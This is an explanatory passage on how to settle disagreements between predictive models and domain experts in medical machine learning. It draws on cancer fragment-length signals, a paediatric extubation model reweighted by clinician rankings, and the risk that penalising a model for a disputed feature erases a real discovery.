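A real biological signal could also mislead if it isn't specific to cancer. Berman and colleagues suggest that unusually short fragments in cancer patients reflect inflammation or another general response of the body, and many illnesses cause inflammation. To test the effect of handling, researchers could split each person's blood sample, process the halves after different delays, and measure how much the classifier's output changes.

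### When the model and the expert disagree

These tests can also settle a disagreement between a model and an expert if the two lead to different predictions about new cases. For example, *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) describes an intensive care model that predicts whether doctors will successfully take a child off a ventilator 12 hours later. The model consists of 46 rules, each describing a group of patients, and 25 clinicians judged whether each group's chance of success was better or worse than average.

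The clinicians' ranking differed most from the model's for a group of lightly sedated children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. None of them had succeeded in the training data, so the model ranked the group last. The clinicians ranked it fourth from the top. They were right to distrust the zero success rate, since 20% of such cases succeeded in the hospital's test data and 40% did at a second hospital.

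Digitale and colleagues then refitted the model with less weight on disputed rules. They measured each dispute as the difference between the two ranks, divided by the spread of the clinicians' answers, so a rule lost more weight if the clinicians agreed with one another. For the group above, the ranks were 1 and 43 and the spread was 0.65, which gives about −65. They also tried deleting the most disputed rules. With the best version, the AUROC fell from 0.817 to 0.814 at the first hospital and rose from 0.791 to 0.799 at the second. That gain is small, and may be optimistic because this was the best of seven versions. The survey had gone to clinicians at both hospitals, so some of them may have known the second hospital's patients.

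Surprise alone doesn't show who is right. The following evidence does more to separate a shortcut from a discovery:

| Check | Points to a shortcut | Points to a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the expert for a reason | The expert can explain how an irrelevant feature got into the data | The expert has simply never seen the feature linked to the outcome |
| Hold the suspected confounder constant | The link disappears | The link remains |
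| Collect data from elsewhere | The feature no longer predicts the outcome | The feature still predicts it |
| Use the feature without the model | It adds nothing to a simple baseline | It improves a simple model or people's own answers |
| Change the feature in the world | The outcome stays the same | The outcome changes as predicted |

The expert's reason determines how much evidence a practitioner should demand. Everyone knows that a copyright tag is not part of a horse, so one removal test is enough to justify a correction. The literature on Alzheimer's disease pointed to methylation but gave no reason to think fragment length was irrelevant.

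The asthma case shows that predictive evidence can't always establish whether a hypothesis is true. Asthma would probably predict lower mortality from pneumonia at any hospital that gives patients with asthma extra care, so the pattern could reappear after retraining, in a simple baseline and in an independent cohort. The prediction would fail only after a hospital acted on it and withdrew that care. Someone could foresee this only if they knew about the extra care or had evidence of what happens without it.

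A disputed feature can also be partly real. The yeast sequences rich in A and T, for example, reflected both the enzyme's bias and a real effect on nucleosomes.

### Correcting away a discovery

Suppose fragment length is a real sign of Alzheimer's disease, but a team trusts the literature and penalises the model for using it. The retrained model would have to rely on methylation or other signals. Nobody has run this experiment, but if methylation did as poorly in a larger study as in Goodfire's small cohort, the correction could turn a useful test into one barely better than guessing.

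The team might not notice the damage. Suppose that length gives the right answer for 80% of people and methylation for 60%, but methylation is right for 78% of the small sample used to check the model. Correcting the model to use methylation instead of length would appear to lower accuracy by 2 percentage points when the true drop was 20. In the study by Digitale and colleagues, reducing the influence of disputed rules lowered the AUROC by only 0.003 at the original hospital. Those rules could have included a correct but surprising one, and the researchers could not have detected its loss from that change in AUROC.

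The new explanation would also be misleading, because it would highlight methylation and other researchers might take this as independent support for the literature, when the team had trained the model to agree with it. Once a model has been trained with an explanation loss, its agreement with the expert is no longer evidence that the expert was right.

A practitioner can avoid much of this risk by keeping the uncorrected model. If a suspected shortcut might harm patients, it makes sense to deploy a corrected version before the question is settled. Researchers can meanwhile use the original model to test whether the disputed feature is real, and remove the penalty if it is.
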